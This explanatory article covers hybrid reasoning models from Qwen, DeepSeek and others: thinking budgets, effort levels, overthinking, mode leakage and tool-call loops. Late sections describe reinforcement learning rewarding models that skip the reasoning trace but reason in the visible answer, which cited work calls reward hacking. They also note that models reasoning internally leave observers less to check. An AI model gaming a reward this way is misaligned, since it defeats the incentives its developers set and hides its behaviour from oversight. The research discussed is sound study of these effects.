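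Junyang Lin, who had led the Qwen team, wrote *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* after leaving Alibaba, according to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. He says the team had originally hoped for a model that could automatically determine how much reasoning a question needed.

In Lin's view, the main difficulty was the data. Companies want an instruct model to be brief, cheap and strict about formats when it labels or rewrites thousands of documents, while a thinking model should use more tokens on hard problems and explore alternatives. Lin argues that without careful curation, the combined data makes the thinking mode bloated and indecisive, and the instruct mode less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to merge the modes and improve its data at the same time.

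Many customers also had reason to prefer separate models, because they used the instruct mode for large batches of routine work, where a thinking mode had no obvious benefit.

Lin had direct experience of the problem, but his essay does not include measurements. The scores for Qwen3-32B partly support his view. The finished model was better at writing to a set length in non-thinking mode (87.3 against 73.5) and far better at maths in thinking mode, so the two modes have different strengths. But fusion and general reinforcement learning improved the thinking mode on most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that merging usually damages both modes.

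The July models don't settle the question either. The Qwen team called them "a big improvement in quality", but it had been revising its training data as well as separating the modes, and better data might also have improved a hybrid model.

Other developers were divided. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released separate Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 in November 2025. As Lin notes, Anthropic had argued when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoning should be part of one model. DeepSeek moved from separate models to a hybrid with V3.1 in August 2025, weeks after Alibaba had switched from a hybrid to separate ones.

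### The return of the switch

Alibaba went back to a single model for each size with Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Qwen's release list has no separate Instruct and Thinking versions after that. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has both the switch between modes and graded reasoning effort.

The return was incomplete, though. Alibaba also released the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but a copy of the model card published by the AI company Interfaze lists non-thinking support as an extra feature of Alibaba's hosted version. Someone who downloads the weights therefore can't count on a supported non-thinking mode.

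A hybrid model halves the memory an operator needs to keep both modes loaded. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B take up 470 gigabytes, so separate Instruct and Thinking versions need 940 gigabytes. With a hybrid, the operator can also use all the hardware for whichever mode is in demand. An operator who only needs direct answers saves no memory, and may be better off with a model trained only for those.

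A hybrid model can still be awkward to use, because developers may have to change the sampling settings whenever they switch modes. For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and no presence penalty in thinking mode, but a temperature of 0.7 and a presence penalty of 1.5 in non-thinking mode. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and a presence penalty discourages the model from repeating tokens.

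Changing the effort mid-conversation can also be slow when the setting is at the top of the prompt, as it is for V4's Think Max. In *Changing reasoning effort requires rebuilding whole kv cache*, a user of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complains that going from xhigh to low in a 100,000-token conversation means reprocessing all of it. Switching between separate models would not avoid this delay.

Lin believes that a successful merge needs a smooth range of effort, and that the model should ideally choose the level itself. Otherwise, he says, a hybrid can behave like two personalities stitched together. Open-weight developers have moved towards graded effort. One is the American company Thinking Machines Lab, whose *Inkling* (2026) describes its 975-billion-parameter model. In Inkling and Qwen3.8-27B, however, someone outside the model can still set the level.

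## How the length of the reasoning is controlled

An effort level influences how much a model reasons but does not set a limit. Serving software can impose a limit, called a thinking budget, by ending the reasoning trace after a set number of tokens. Researchers have also trained models to decide for each question whether to reason at all.

### Cutting the trace at a budget

Suppose a user gives Qwen3 a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens. The model starts its trace as usual while the serving software counts. If the model closes the trace after 1,200 tokens, the budget has no effect. If it is still reasoning at token 2,000, the software stops it and adds a closing sentence and the closing think tag. Alibaba's sentence, given in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, mentions the user's limited time and continues "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". The model then answers from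 whatever reasoning it has completed:

If L ≤ B: a ~ p_θ(a | x, r₁ … r_L)

If L > B: a ~ p_θ(a | x, r₁ … r_B, c)

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer, and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the trace. L is the length the trace would have reached, B is the budget, and c is the text the software adds.

The prompt does not mention the budget, so the model cannot plan for it. In the question about the divisors of 360, cutting the reasoning off just after "2³ · 3² · 5" would leave the model with a useful factorisation, but cutting it off ten tokens earlier might leave it with nothing useful. The closing sentence is in the first person although the model did not write it, so someone reading the trace later could mistake it for the model's own words.

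Alibaba says it did not explicitly train Qwen3 to answer from an unfinished trace, and that the ability emerged from training on both full and empty traces. One way to test this explanation would be to truncate the pre-fusion model's traces in the same way and compare the answers.

Alibaba tested Qwen3-235B-A22B with different budgets on four benchmarks in maths, programming and science, and the scores rose smoothly as the budget grew. It expects further gains from outputs longer than 32,000 tokens. The smooth curve is an average over many questions. On each question, the model probably goes from a wrong answer to a right one at a particular point in the trace, which differs between questions.

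### Budgets on images, video and games

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S1Arena-MM*, measured how thinking budgets affect answers to questions about images and video, such as whether a meme is hateful or a pedestrian is about to cross the road. (This is Lang Lin, not Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team.) Thirteen of the open models they tested have a thinking mode, and each wrote one reasoning trace per question, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. The researchers then cut that trace at 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 0 tokens, closed it with the model's usual marker, and read the probability of each answer option immediately after the marker. Because every budget uses the same trace, results differ between budgets only because of where the trace was cut.

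With the full 2,048 tokens, thinking improved accuracy for all 13 models on images and for 12 on video. The table shows five of them, with accuracy in per cent and the average length of the trace in tokens:

| Model | Images, thinking off | Images, thinking on | Trace | Video, thinking off | Video, thinking on | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8 | 70.6 | 407 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 1,099 |
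| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64.5 | 68.5 | 969 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 1,181 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.5 | 68.4 | 563 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 1,086 |
| DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B | 61.9 | 65.4 | 246 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 640 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 384 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 331 |

A small thinking budget can give worse results than no thinking. DiffusionGemma's accuracy was more than 13 points lower with a 128-token budget than with thinking off, on both images and video. The budget probably ran out while the model was still describing the image or video. Lin and colleagues also didn't add a closing sentence like Alibaba's, so the trace could stop mid-phrase.

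Larger budgets did not help on every task. Two of the video tasks require predicting physical outcomes, such as whether objects will touch, and guessing would be right half the time. No model with a thinking mode scored above 58% on either task at any budget.

The best evidence that models can use an unfinished reasoning trace comes from games. Each model played from screenshots and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before each move while the game was paused. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1,973 tokens per move, so the software must have cut off most of its traces. Its progress in a set of browser games still rose from 29.5% without thinking to 40.8% with it, and all 13 models improved on those games.

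Other results cast some doubt on whether a model needs Alibaba's fusion stage to answer well without a reasoning trace. Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which also handles audio, as separate Instruct and Thinking models. When Lin and colleagues gave the Thinking model an empty think block, it answered 57.5% of the image questions correctly, compared with 54.3% for the Instruct model. It also scored slightly higher on video, but lower on audio. However, these questions are multiple choice, and writing a full answer without a trace may be harder for a model trained to think first.

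Thinking made most of the models' probabilities less reliable, even where it made their answers more accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Lower is better. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time:

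| Probability it gives its own answer | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0.60 |

The second model is overconfident, so it gets a worse score for the same accuracy. With thinking on, the Brier score got worse for 10 of the 13 models on images and 12 on video. Qwen3.8-27B's score on images worsened from 0.439 to 0.528, although its accuracy rose by nearly six points. One likely reason is that once a trace has reached a conclusion, the model puts almost all its probability on that option. A moderation service that sends uncertain cases to a person would then send fewer of the model's mistakes, because fewer of them would look uncertain.

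### Why a budget of zero is not the non-thinking mode

A budget of zero and the non-thinking mode both leave an empty trace, but the prompt before it may be different. In the notation used earlier, the two settings are:

Budget of zero: p(a | x_thinking, r = empty)

Non-thinking mode: p(a | x_non-thinking, r = empty)

The two strings in Lin and colleagues' experiment were identical for the Qwen3.5 models, so there was nothing to compare. The thinking prompt for Qwen3.8-27B has an extra line that sets the reasoning effort, and the one for Google's Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma has a flag that turns thinking on. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with a budget of zero than with thinking off.

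This is probably because the models had seen few or no training examples in which a prompt asked for reasoning and an empty trace followed. In non-thinking mode, the prompt and the empty trace match the training data. The loss applies only to models whose thinking and non-thinking prompts differ, and the researchers measured it only on multiple-choice questions.

A developer who wants no reasoning should therefore use the model's own switch instead of setting the budget to zero. With the original Qwen3, whose default prompt contains no flag, the two methods would differ mainly in Alibaba's closing sentence.

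### What an effort level changes

A budget has no effect on the trace until the trace reaches the limit, whereas an effort level changes what the model writes from the first token. At low effort, a model can plan a short solution and finish it. With an effort level, though, nobody knows in advance how long the trace will be.

Inkling has an unusually fine scale. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort*, a developer can set any value from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0. The company also gives names to six points on the scale:

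| None | Minimal | Low | Medium | High (default) | Xhigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Higher values generally encourage more reasoning, but the values are not shares of a maximum length, so 0.6 does not mean twice as many tokens as 0.3. The uneven spacing suggests that small changes have a larger effect near the ends of the scale. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a higher value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response on every question, and advises developers to compare several responses or average scores. A value of 0.0 steers the model towards no reasoning but does not rule reasoning out.

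The names are also an unreliable guide, because services that offer Inkling through an interface modelled on OpenAI's or Anthropic's may assign different numbers to the same names.

Since effort sets no limit, developers usually need a token limit too. The common max_tokens setting covers both the trace and the answer, and generation stops when the model reaches it. If that happens during the trace, the user gets no answer. A thinking budget avoids this by ending the trace while there is still room for an answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers who raise Inkling's effort may also need to raise max_tokens.

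Developers who fine-tune Inkling can also weaken the scale by accident. The company tells them to generate training responses at one effort value and use the same value in the training prompts, but its standard tools for building datasets default to 0.9. If a developer generated short responses at 0.3 and left the default unchanged, the model would learn to reason briefly at 0.9 as well.

Thinking Machines Lab has published a chart of Inkling's scores on three benchmarks against the average number of tokens it generates at different effort values. Competing models appear only at their default settings, so the chart shows what Inkling gains from longer reasoning, but not whether a competitor on a lower setting would score as well with the same number of tokens.

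The task also affects the length of the trace. In the S1Arena-MM tests, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an average of 407 tokens for an image question, 1,099 for a video question and 1,636 for a move in a game, and the cap limited the longer traces. The averages for MiniCPM-o 4.5 varied little, at 384, 331 and 366.

### What overthinking costs

Willison's two pelican drawings show what Qwen3.8-27B's default effort, xhigh, can cost on a home computer:

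| | Xhigh | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the trace | 22,276 | 0 |
| Tokens in the answer | 3,223 | 3,715 |
| Time | 21 minutes | 137 seconds |
| Tokens per second | About 20 | About 27 |

The trace accounts for 87% of the tokens in the first run and about 18 of its 21 minutes. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, generating the trace took about 1.2 quadrillion operations. The first run generated nearly seven times as many tokens as the second but took nine times as long. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, which could explain the lower speed. The hardware could also explain it, because Willison was using two different machines and doesn't say which one produced each drawing.

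At the same speed, a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens would have cut the first run to a little over four minutes, though the drawing might not have been as good. Willison called the first run's drawing by far the best pelican he had got from a model running locally, but said it was not worth the wait. He made only one drawing at each setting, so luck may have played a part.

Willison found that long traces also used up the model's whole context, even on mundane problems. LM Studio initially set the context to 8,192 tokens, which had to hold the prompt, the trace and the answer, so an answer of 3,223 tokens would leave fewer than 5,000 for the other two. Willison had to raise the limit to the maximum of 262,144.

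Overthinking can also make the answer worse. Willison asked the model, still at xhigh, to "draw an svg of a circle" (SVG is a format for images written as code). The trace starts with a note that the request is simple, but goes on to consider guide circles, tick marks, a gradient and a pulsing glow. After several minutes, the model produced an animation that Willison found beautiful but "entirely not what I had asked for". The template may be partly responsible, since at xhigh it includes an instruction to consider alternatives.

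### Traces that do not end

The closing think tag is a token like any other, and a trace ends only when the model generates it. As a simplification, suppose the chance of this is the same at every position and call it h. Then:

average length of a trace = 1 / h

chance that a trace is longer than B tokens = (1 − h)^B

If h, the chance that the next token is the closing tag, is 1 in 500, traces average 500 tokens and about 2% run past 2,048. If h is 1 in 5,000, about 66% do. In a real trace, h changes from token to token, and it should be high after a clear conclusion and low in the middle of a calculation. The worst case is a model that starts repeating itself, because repeated text tends to make further repetition more likely. The chance of a closing tag can then stay close to zero, and the trace continues until an outside limit stops it.

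Evaluators set limits even when they want a model to reason freely. Alibaba capped Qwen3's outputs at 32,768 tokens in most of its own tests and at 38,912 on the AIME maths problems. If a test has only an overall limit, a reasoning trace that never finishes counts as a wrong answer, even if the model had found the solution halfway through. Closing the trace and asking for an answer would recover some of those points, so two evaluations of the same model can give different scores depending on how they handle the limit.

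In the S1Arena-MM games, the four smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, averaged between 1,868 and 1,973 tokens per move, close to the cap of 2,048. Across all the models with a thinking mode, up to 92% of traces in the games and 39% on video reached the cap. Many of these might have ended by themselves at 3,000 or 10,000 tokens, so it is unclear which traces were slow and which would never have finished.

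### Models that decide for themselves

With budgets and effort levels, a person or a program has to judge how hard a question is. *AdaptThink* (2025) instead trains a reasoning model to decide with its first token whether to reason. If that token is the closing think tag, the trace is empty and the model answers directly. Any other token begins a trace.

The aim is to answer directly as often as possible without losing accuracy:

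maximise E[ D(y) ]

subject to E[ R(x, y) ] ≥ E[ R_ref(x) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a question, and y is the model's response to it.
- D(y) is 1 if the first token of y is the closing think tag, and 0 otherwise.
- R(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- R_ref(x) is the accuracy on x of the original model, before this training.
- E is the average over questions and responses.

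A limit of this kind is awkward to enforce during training, so *AdaptThink* turns it into a penalty with a weight λ:

maximise E[ D(y) + λ · (R(x, y) − R_ref(x)) ]

Take λ = 20 and two invented questions. R_ref is the same whichever way the model responds, so the comparison can leave it out.

| Question | Accuracy with a trace | Accuracy without | Value with a trace | Value without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
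| Easy | 0.95 | 0.93 | 20 · 0.95 = 19.0 | 1 + 20 · 0.93 = 19.6 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.30 | 20 · 0.80 = 16.0 | 1 + 20 · 0.30 = 7.0 |

Training pushes the model to answer the easy question directly and to reason about the hard one. In general, training favors a direct answer whenever it lowers accuracy by less than 1/λ, which is 0.05 here. With a fixed λ, the penalty therefore allows small losses in accuracy that the original limit would have ruled out. If the model lost two points of accuracy on every easy question and gained nothing elsewhere, its overall accuracy would fall.

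The objective also does not depend on trace length. When the model reasons, 500 tokens and 20,000 tokens count the same, so this objective alone does not reduce overthinking on questions that need a trace. A length penalty would address that.

Training is hard to start because a reasoning model almost never begins a response with the closing tag. If it does so once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 will usually contain no direct answers, and the algorithm cannot learn when they are good enough. AdaptThink uses importance sampling to balance the two kinds of response in the training data. The sampler produces direct answers far more often than the model would, and the algorithm corrects for this by weighting each response by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. The algorithm can then compare both kinds throughout training, even after the model mostly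 produces one kind.

A model that chooses when to reason should at least do better than choosing at random. On the S1Arena-MM image questions, Qwen3.8-27B reaches 70.6% accuracy with 407 tokens per question when it always reasons, and 64.8% when it never does. Choosing at random for each question, with equal odds, would give about 67.7% with an average of 204 tokens. A model that chose well would get higher accuracy with the same number of tokens, because it would use them on the questions where reasoning changes the answer.

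Recognising those questions in advance may be difficult. In one S1Arena-MM video task, a model must decide whether a request should go to a slower model. Lin and colleagues tested 12 models built to decide in a single pass, without writing any text. The best was right 64.6% of the time, and the other 11 scored between 47.8% and 56.4%. Chance would be 50% if half the requests needed the slower model. AdaptThink has an advantage over these models because it learns from the successes and failures of the model that makes the choice. If that model wrongly closes its trace on a hard question, any further reasoning has to go into the visible answer.

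## Why the non-thinking mode still reasons

Mode leakage is reasoning that appears in a model's visible answer even though the user chose the non-thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, using a 2024 AIME maths competition question about a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10. In thinking mode, the model gave the correct answer, 113. In non-thinking mode, it left the think block empty, as it should, but then wrote words such as "Wait" in the visible answer and finished with 51.

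Leakage is hard to define because a direct answer may properly include some working. If the question is how many divisors 360 has, "360 = 2³ · 3² · 5, so it has 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 divisors" is a short solution. An answer that tries one method, doubts it and starts again is closer to a reasoning trace. Researchers therefore measure the length of the answer and count reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

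Wang and colleagues checked the word count with a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, on three sizes of Qwen3. The judge found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking outputs that, according to the paper, the word count had flagged. These figures support the word count but don't show how common leakage is. The judge found no reasoning in answers from an older chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Those answers average 703 tokens on maths questions and must include working, so the judge was presumably detecting signs of deliberation.

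### Qwen3 against an older chat model

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, which has the same two lead authors, compared Qwen3-8B with that older model on MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME24 and GPQA (hard science questions). The reflection-word counts are totals over all answers.

| Test | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
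| MATH500 | Accuracy | 59.94% | 82.90% | 92.82% |
| | Average tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Accuracy | 6.67% | 24.00% | 63.33% |
| | Average tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Accuracy | 30.15% | 47.93% | 59.14% |
| | Average tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

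The switch removes about 99% of the reflection words on all three tests. But on AIME24 it removes only 64% of the tokens, leaving answers more than twice as long as the older model's.

The comparison with Qwen2.5 can't show how much leakage contributes to the scores. Qwen3-8B is newer and would probably be better at maths even without leakage, so the 17-point gap on AIME24 reflects general progress as well as leakage. The baseline is also uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports different scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13.33% on AIME24 and 74.96% on MATH500.

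### Three models from one base

To remove the difference in age, the researchers trained three models from the same base on 80,000 maths examples each. One saw only thinking examples, one only non-thinking examples, and the third a mixture of about five to four. They did this with two bases, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These are the MATH500 results:

| Base | Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words |
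| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Thinking only | Thinking | 86.66% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| | Mixed | Thinking | 86.12% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| | Non-thinking only | Non-thinking | 53.10% | 430 | 0 |
| | Mixed | Non-thinking | 77.42% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thinking only | Thinking | 85.52% | 4,079 | 127,763 |
| | Mixed | Thinking | 72.18% | 6,152 | 196,369 |
| | Non-thinking only | Non-thinking | 21.00% | 510 | 0 |
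| | Mixed | Non-thinking | 42.76% | 770 | 1,093 |

The models trained only on non-thinking examples wrote no reflection words, so in the mixed models these words must come from the thinking examples. The mixed Qwen model used 61% as many reflection words in non-thinking mode as in thinking mode, and it scored 24 points higher than the model trained without thinking traces.

Llama gained nearly as much accuracy, 22 points, with only 260 extra tokens per answer and few reflection words. Leaked reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The traces may have taught Llama some maths that it could also use in short answers.

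The paper's conclusion that mixing leaves the thinking mode intact is true only of Qwen. The mixed Llama model lost 13 points on MATH500 in thinking mode and fell from 40.67% to 10.00% on AIME24. It was trained on about 44,000 thinking examples instead of 80,000, which may account for part of the loss.

### Four ways to train for less leakage

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* then varied the training data, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1 had written the thinking examples, and the short solutions came from a public maths collection. Each row below changes one factor and gives the effect on non-thinking answers to MATH500:

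| Change | Examples | Tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| | 80,000 | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| Two non-thinking examples per thinking example, instead of about one | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then the mixture | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |
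| | 140,000 | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% |

More training data shortened the answers most, but mainly in maths. On GPQA's science questions, the average length fell only from 5,503 tokens to 4,583, still well above the 977 the model used before any of this training. All the training examples were maths problems, so the model may have learned to be brief on little besides maths.

Using different questions for each mode also helped Qwen, although it lowered accuracy by seven points at 80,000 examples. When the number of examples is fixed, using each question in only one mode about doubles the number of questions, so greater variety could explain the result. With Llama, this change affected output length by less than 5%.

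**A larger share of non-thinking examples** shortened the non-thinking mode's answers only up to a point. With four non-thinking examples per thinking example, answers were 789 tokens long, no shorter than with two. The larger share also lowered the thinking mode's AIME24 score, from 27.67% with the roughly even mixture to 25.00% with two and 20.56% with four.

Training on thinking examples first, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, shortened Qwen's answers at every scale but lowered its accuracy by 11 to 19 points until the training set reached 140,000 examples. Llama still lost seven points at that size.

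The recommended recipe combines 140,000 examples with the two-phase order. It keeps the same questions for both modes, because using each question only once would have left less data. Compared with the 80,000-example mixture, it cut MATH500 answers from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and maths, accuracy fell from 80.97% to 60.61% as the answers got shorter, probably because the leaked reasoning had been helping the model answer correctly.

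### The interference hypothesis

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* attributes leakage to interference: both modes use the same weights, so training one changes the other. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues work out when it would apply. To a first approximation, one training step on the mixture changes the non-thinking loss by:

ΔL₀ ≈ −η · (π₀ · ‖g₀‖² + π₁ · g₀·g₁)

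The symbols mean the following:

- L₀ is the loss on non-thinking examples, which training tries to reduce.
- η is the size of the training step.
- π₀ and π₁ are the shares of non-thinking and thinking examples.
- g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which each would increase fastest.
- g₀·g₁ is their dot product, which is negative when the two modes pull the weights in opposing directions.

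Suppose the shares are equal and the gradients are g₀ = (1, 0) for the non-thinking mode and g₁ = (−2, 1) for the thinking mode. Then ‖g₀‖² is 1 and g₀·g₁ is −2, so the non-thinking loss changes by −η · (0.5 − 1) = +0.5η. The step helps the thinking mode but makes the non-thinking mode worse. Long traces could make this more common. If training sums the loss over tokens, a 4,000-token trace contributes ten times as many terms as a 400-token answer.

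The formula shows that interference is possible, but not how often the gradients conflict in a real model. A more practical test is to give the two modes separate weights and see whether leakage falls.

### Separate weights for each mode

In Path-Lock Expert, Wang and colleagues gave the thinking and non-thinking modes separate copies of every feed-forward block and shared the rest of the model between them. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. The last /think or /no_think in the prompt selects one set of copies for the whole response. During training, a thinking example updates the thinking copies and the shared weights, but not the non-thinking copies.

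The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage as an ordinary one, while two separate models need twice as much. Computation per token stays the same because only one copy runs. However, the current implementation can't batch requests for different modes together, which would be inconvenient on a busy server.

The researchers trained it on 27,000 examples of each kind, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model with the two-phase method. These are the non-thinking results on AIME24:

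| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 63.33% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Ordinary two-phase training | 35.33% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 44.67% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

In non-thinking mode, Path-Lock Expert's answers were half as long as the ordinary hybrid's and more accurate, while its thinking mode scored about the same (61.33% against 60.00%). On GPQA-Diamond, it cut non-thinking answers from 2,514 tokens to 736 with almost no change in accuracy. This is decent evidence that sharing the feed-forward weights contributes to reasoning leaking into the non-thinking mode.

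The reported gains for Qwen2.5-7B are larger (26.00% on AIME24 against 3.33%) but harder to trust. The paper says the same new dataset was used for both models, but another of its tables lists the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-7B under an older dataset.

An average response of 4,101 tokens is still much longer than a direct answer. The researchers had also removed every non-thinking training answer that contained a reflection word. Both models in the comparison learned from the filtered answers, but a low count of reflection words may partly mean that the model reasons without using words like "wait".

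A second experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no instruction training. On MATH500, Path-Lock Expert's non-thinking mode scored 64.5% with 368 tokens, close to the 64.3% with 358 tokens of a separate model trained only on non-thinking examples. The two modes were about as independent as two separate models, although this experiment had no ordinary hybrid for comparison. On AIME24, the non-thinking mode answered only 3.33% of problems correctly.

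The first row of the AIME24 table is hard to explain by mixing alone. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct after it split the two modes. The model has no thinking mode, but it reasons for nearly 10,000 tokens in its visible answer, and adding /no_think to the prompt only reduced this to 7,950. Wang and colleagues point to the model's origins in a hybrid. Later training may also have encouraged this behavior.

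### How reinforcement learning brings reasoning back

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can reward reasoning that leaks into the non-thinking mode. Responses that work through a hard question at length are more likely to be correct, so training favours them even when nobody asked for reasoning.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that a large part of the improvement in non-thinking scores from reinforcement learning comes from leakage. Interventions on the model's weights, activations and individual attention heads all supported this explanation. A higher non-thinking score can therefore mean that the model has begun to use abilities it already had in thinking mode, without learning to solve anything new.

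The incentive is stronger when a model gets a bonus for skipping the trace. In the earlier AdaptThink example, a hard question was worth 16 points with a trace and 7 with a direct answer. If the model skips the trace but does the same reasoning in its answer, it gets 1 + 20 · 0.80 = 17 points.

*Thinking Leakage* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models kept reasoning in non-thinking mode. Gan and colleagues called this reward hacking and set a separate length limit on direct answers for each question, while another group used one fixed limit. A third group set no limit, and its model's "non-thinking" answers grew nearly as long as its thinking ones.

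The two Wang papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't show how much newer hybrids such as Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4 still reason in non-thinking mode. An operator can measure this by running the same questions in both modes and comparing the output lengths.

### Whether leakage is a fault

Reasoning in the non-thinking mode is a problem for developers who chose that mode to get short answers. The model takes longer and costs more to run, and if the token limit is set for a short reply, the response may stop before it reaches the answer. The reasoning also stays in the conversation as part of the answer, so the model may have to process it again on later turns.

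Removing the written reasoning from a model's non-thinking mode can make its answers less accurate. Wang and colleagues retrained Path-Lock Expert on non-thinking examples that another model had condensed, and reported that accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500. They took this as evidence that their original results did not come from copying a stronger model's style. The drop also suggests that the model needed the written steps. Its size is uncertain because the paper labels the model as Qwen3-4B-Base, while the original scores match those of the hybrid Qwen3-4B.

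*Thinking Leakage* argues that a hybrid model already offers this ability in its thinking mode, so having it in non-thinking mode is not in itself an improvement. But a little reasoning can use tokens efficiently. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used about 1,160 tokens per correct answer in non-thinking mode and 4,720 in thinking mode. The figures were much closer on AIME24, at about 16,900 and 18,000. Leakage in effect gives the user a low effort level that nobody selected. A developer who wants that trade-off would do better with a model that offers low effort as a setting.

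A service that hides reasoning traces usually still shows the whole answer, so users can read any reasoning that leaks into it. If a developer trains the model to stop leaking reasoning but the model still works through the problem internally, observers have less text to check.

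## How tool calls enter the reasoning

In the cases described so far, the model writes everything added to the context after the prompt. A tool call adds the tool's output, and the model continues reasoning from it.

### One question, two tools

Suppose a user asks how many people there are per square kilometre in Iceland. The model has one tool that searches the web and another that runs Python code. The token counts and figures in this table are illustrative:

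| Writer | Text | Tokens | Context so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template | Instructions, tool descriptions, the question | 600 | 600 |
| Model | Reasoning: this needs a recent population and the area | 120 | 720 |
| Model | Call to the search tool, with a query | 30 | 750 |
| Harness | Search results with two population figures and an area of 103,000 km² | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| Model | Reasoning: the figures are from different years, so take the newer one, 390,000 | 150 | 2,400 |
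| Model | Call to Python: 390000 / 103000 | 40 | 2,440 |
| Harness | Program output: 3.786 | 10 | 2,450 |
| Model | Reasoning: the size is plausible, so round it | 60 | 2,510 |
| Model | Answer: about 3.8 people per square kilometre | 40 | 2,550 |

The model ends each tool call with a special marker, and the serving software stops generation when the marker appears. The harness reads the tool's name and inputs, runs the tool, puts the output into a message and sends the whole context back to the model. No computation is left suspended in the network while the tool runs. Resuming after a result is the same operation as starting a response, since in both cases the model reads a string and predicts the next token.

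With x for the prompt, r for reasoning, c for a call, o for a tool's output and a for the answer, the loop is:

r₁, c₁ ~ p_θ(· | x)

o₁ = output of c₁

r₂, c₂ ~ p_θ(· | x, r₁, c₁, o₁)

o₂ = output of c₂

r₃, a ~ p_θ(· | x, r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂)

The model's probabilities determine the reasoning, the calls and the answer, but not the tool outputs o₁ and o₂. If the search engine returns different pages tomorrow, the same weights and prompt can lead to a different answer, even if the software always picks the most probable token.

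The model wrote 440 of the 2,550 tokens in this example, and more than half were search results. The harness sent the context three times, at 600, 2,250 and 2,450 tokens, for a total of 5,300 input tokens. A server that saves its intermediate results has to process only the 2,110 tokens that the template and the tools added.

Long tasks can fill the context. Willison gives Kimi K2 Thinking's context as 256,000 tokens. If all of its claimed 200 to 300 calls have to fit, each step can average only about 850 to 1,280 tokens, less than the single set of search results above. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), more than 20% of the cases in DeepSeek's search tests exceeded that model's 128,000-token limit. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the model scored 51.4 without context management and 67.6 with it.

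A thinking budget caps the length of one reasoning trace, but a tool-call loop also needs a cap on the number of steps. When Moonshot tested Kimi K2.6 on images with a Python tool, it allowed up to 50 steps and 65,536 tokens per step, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*.

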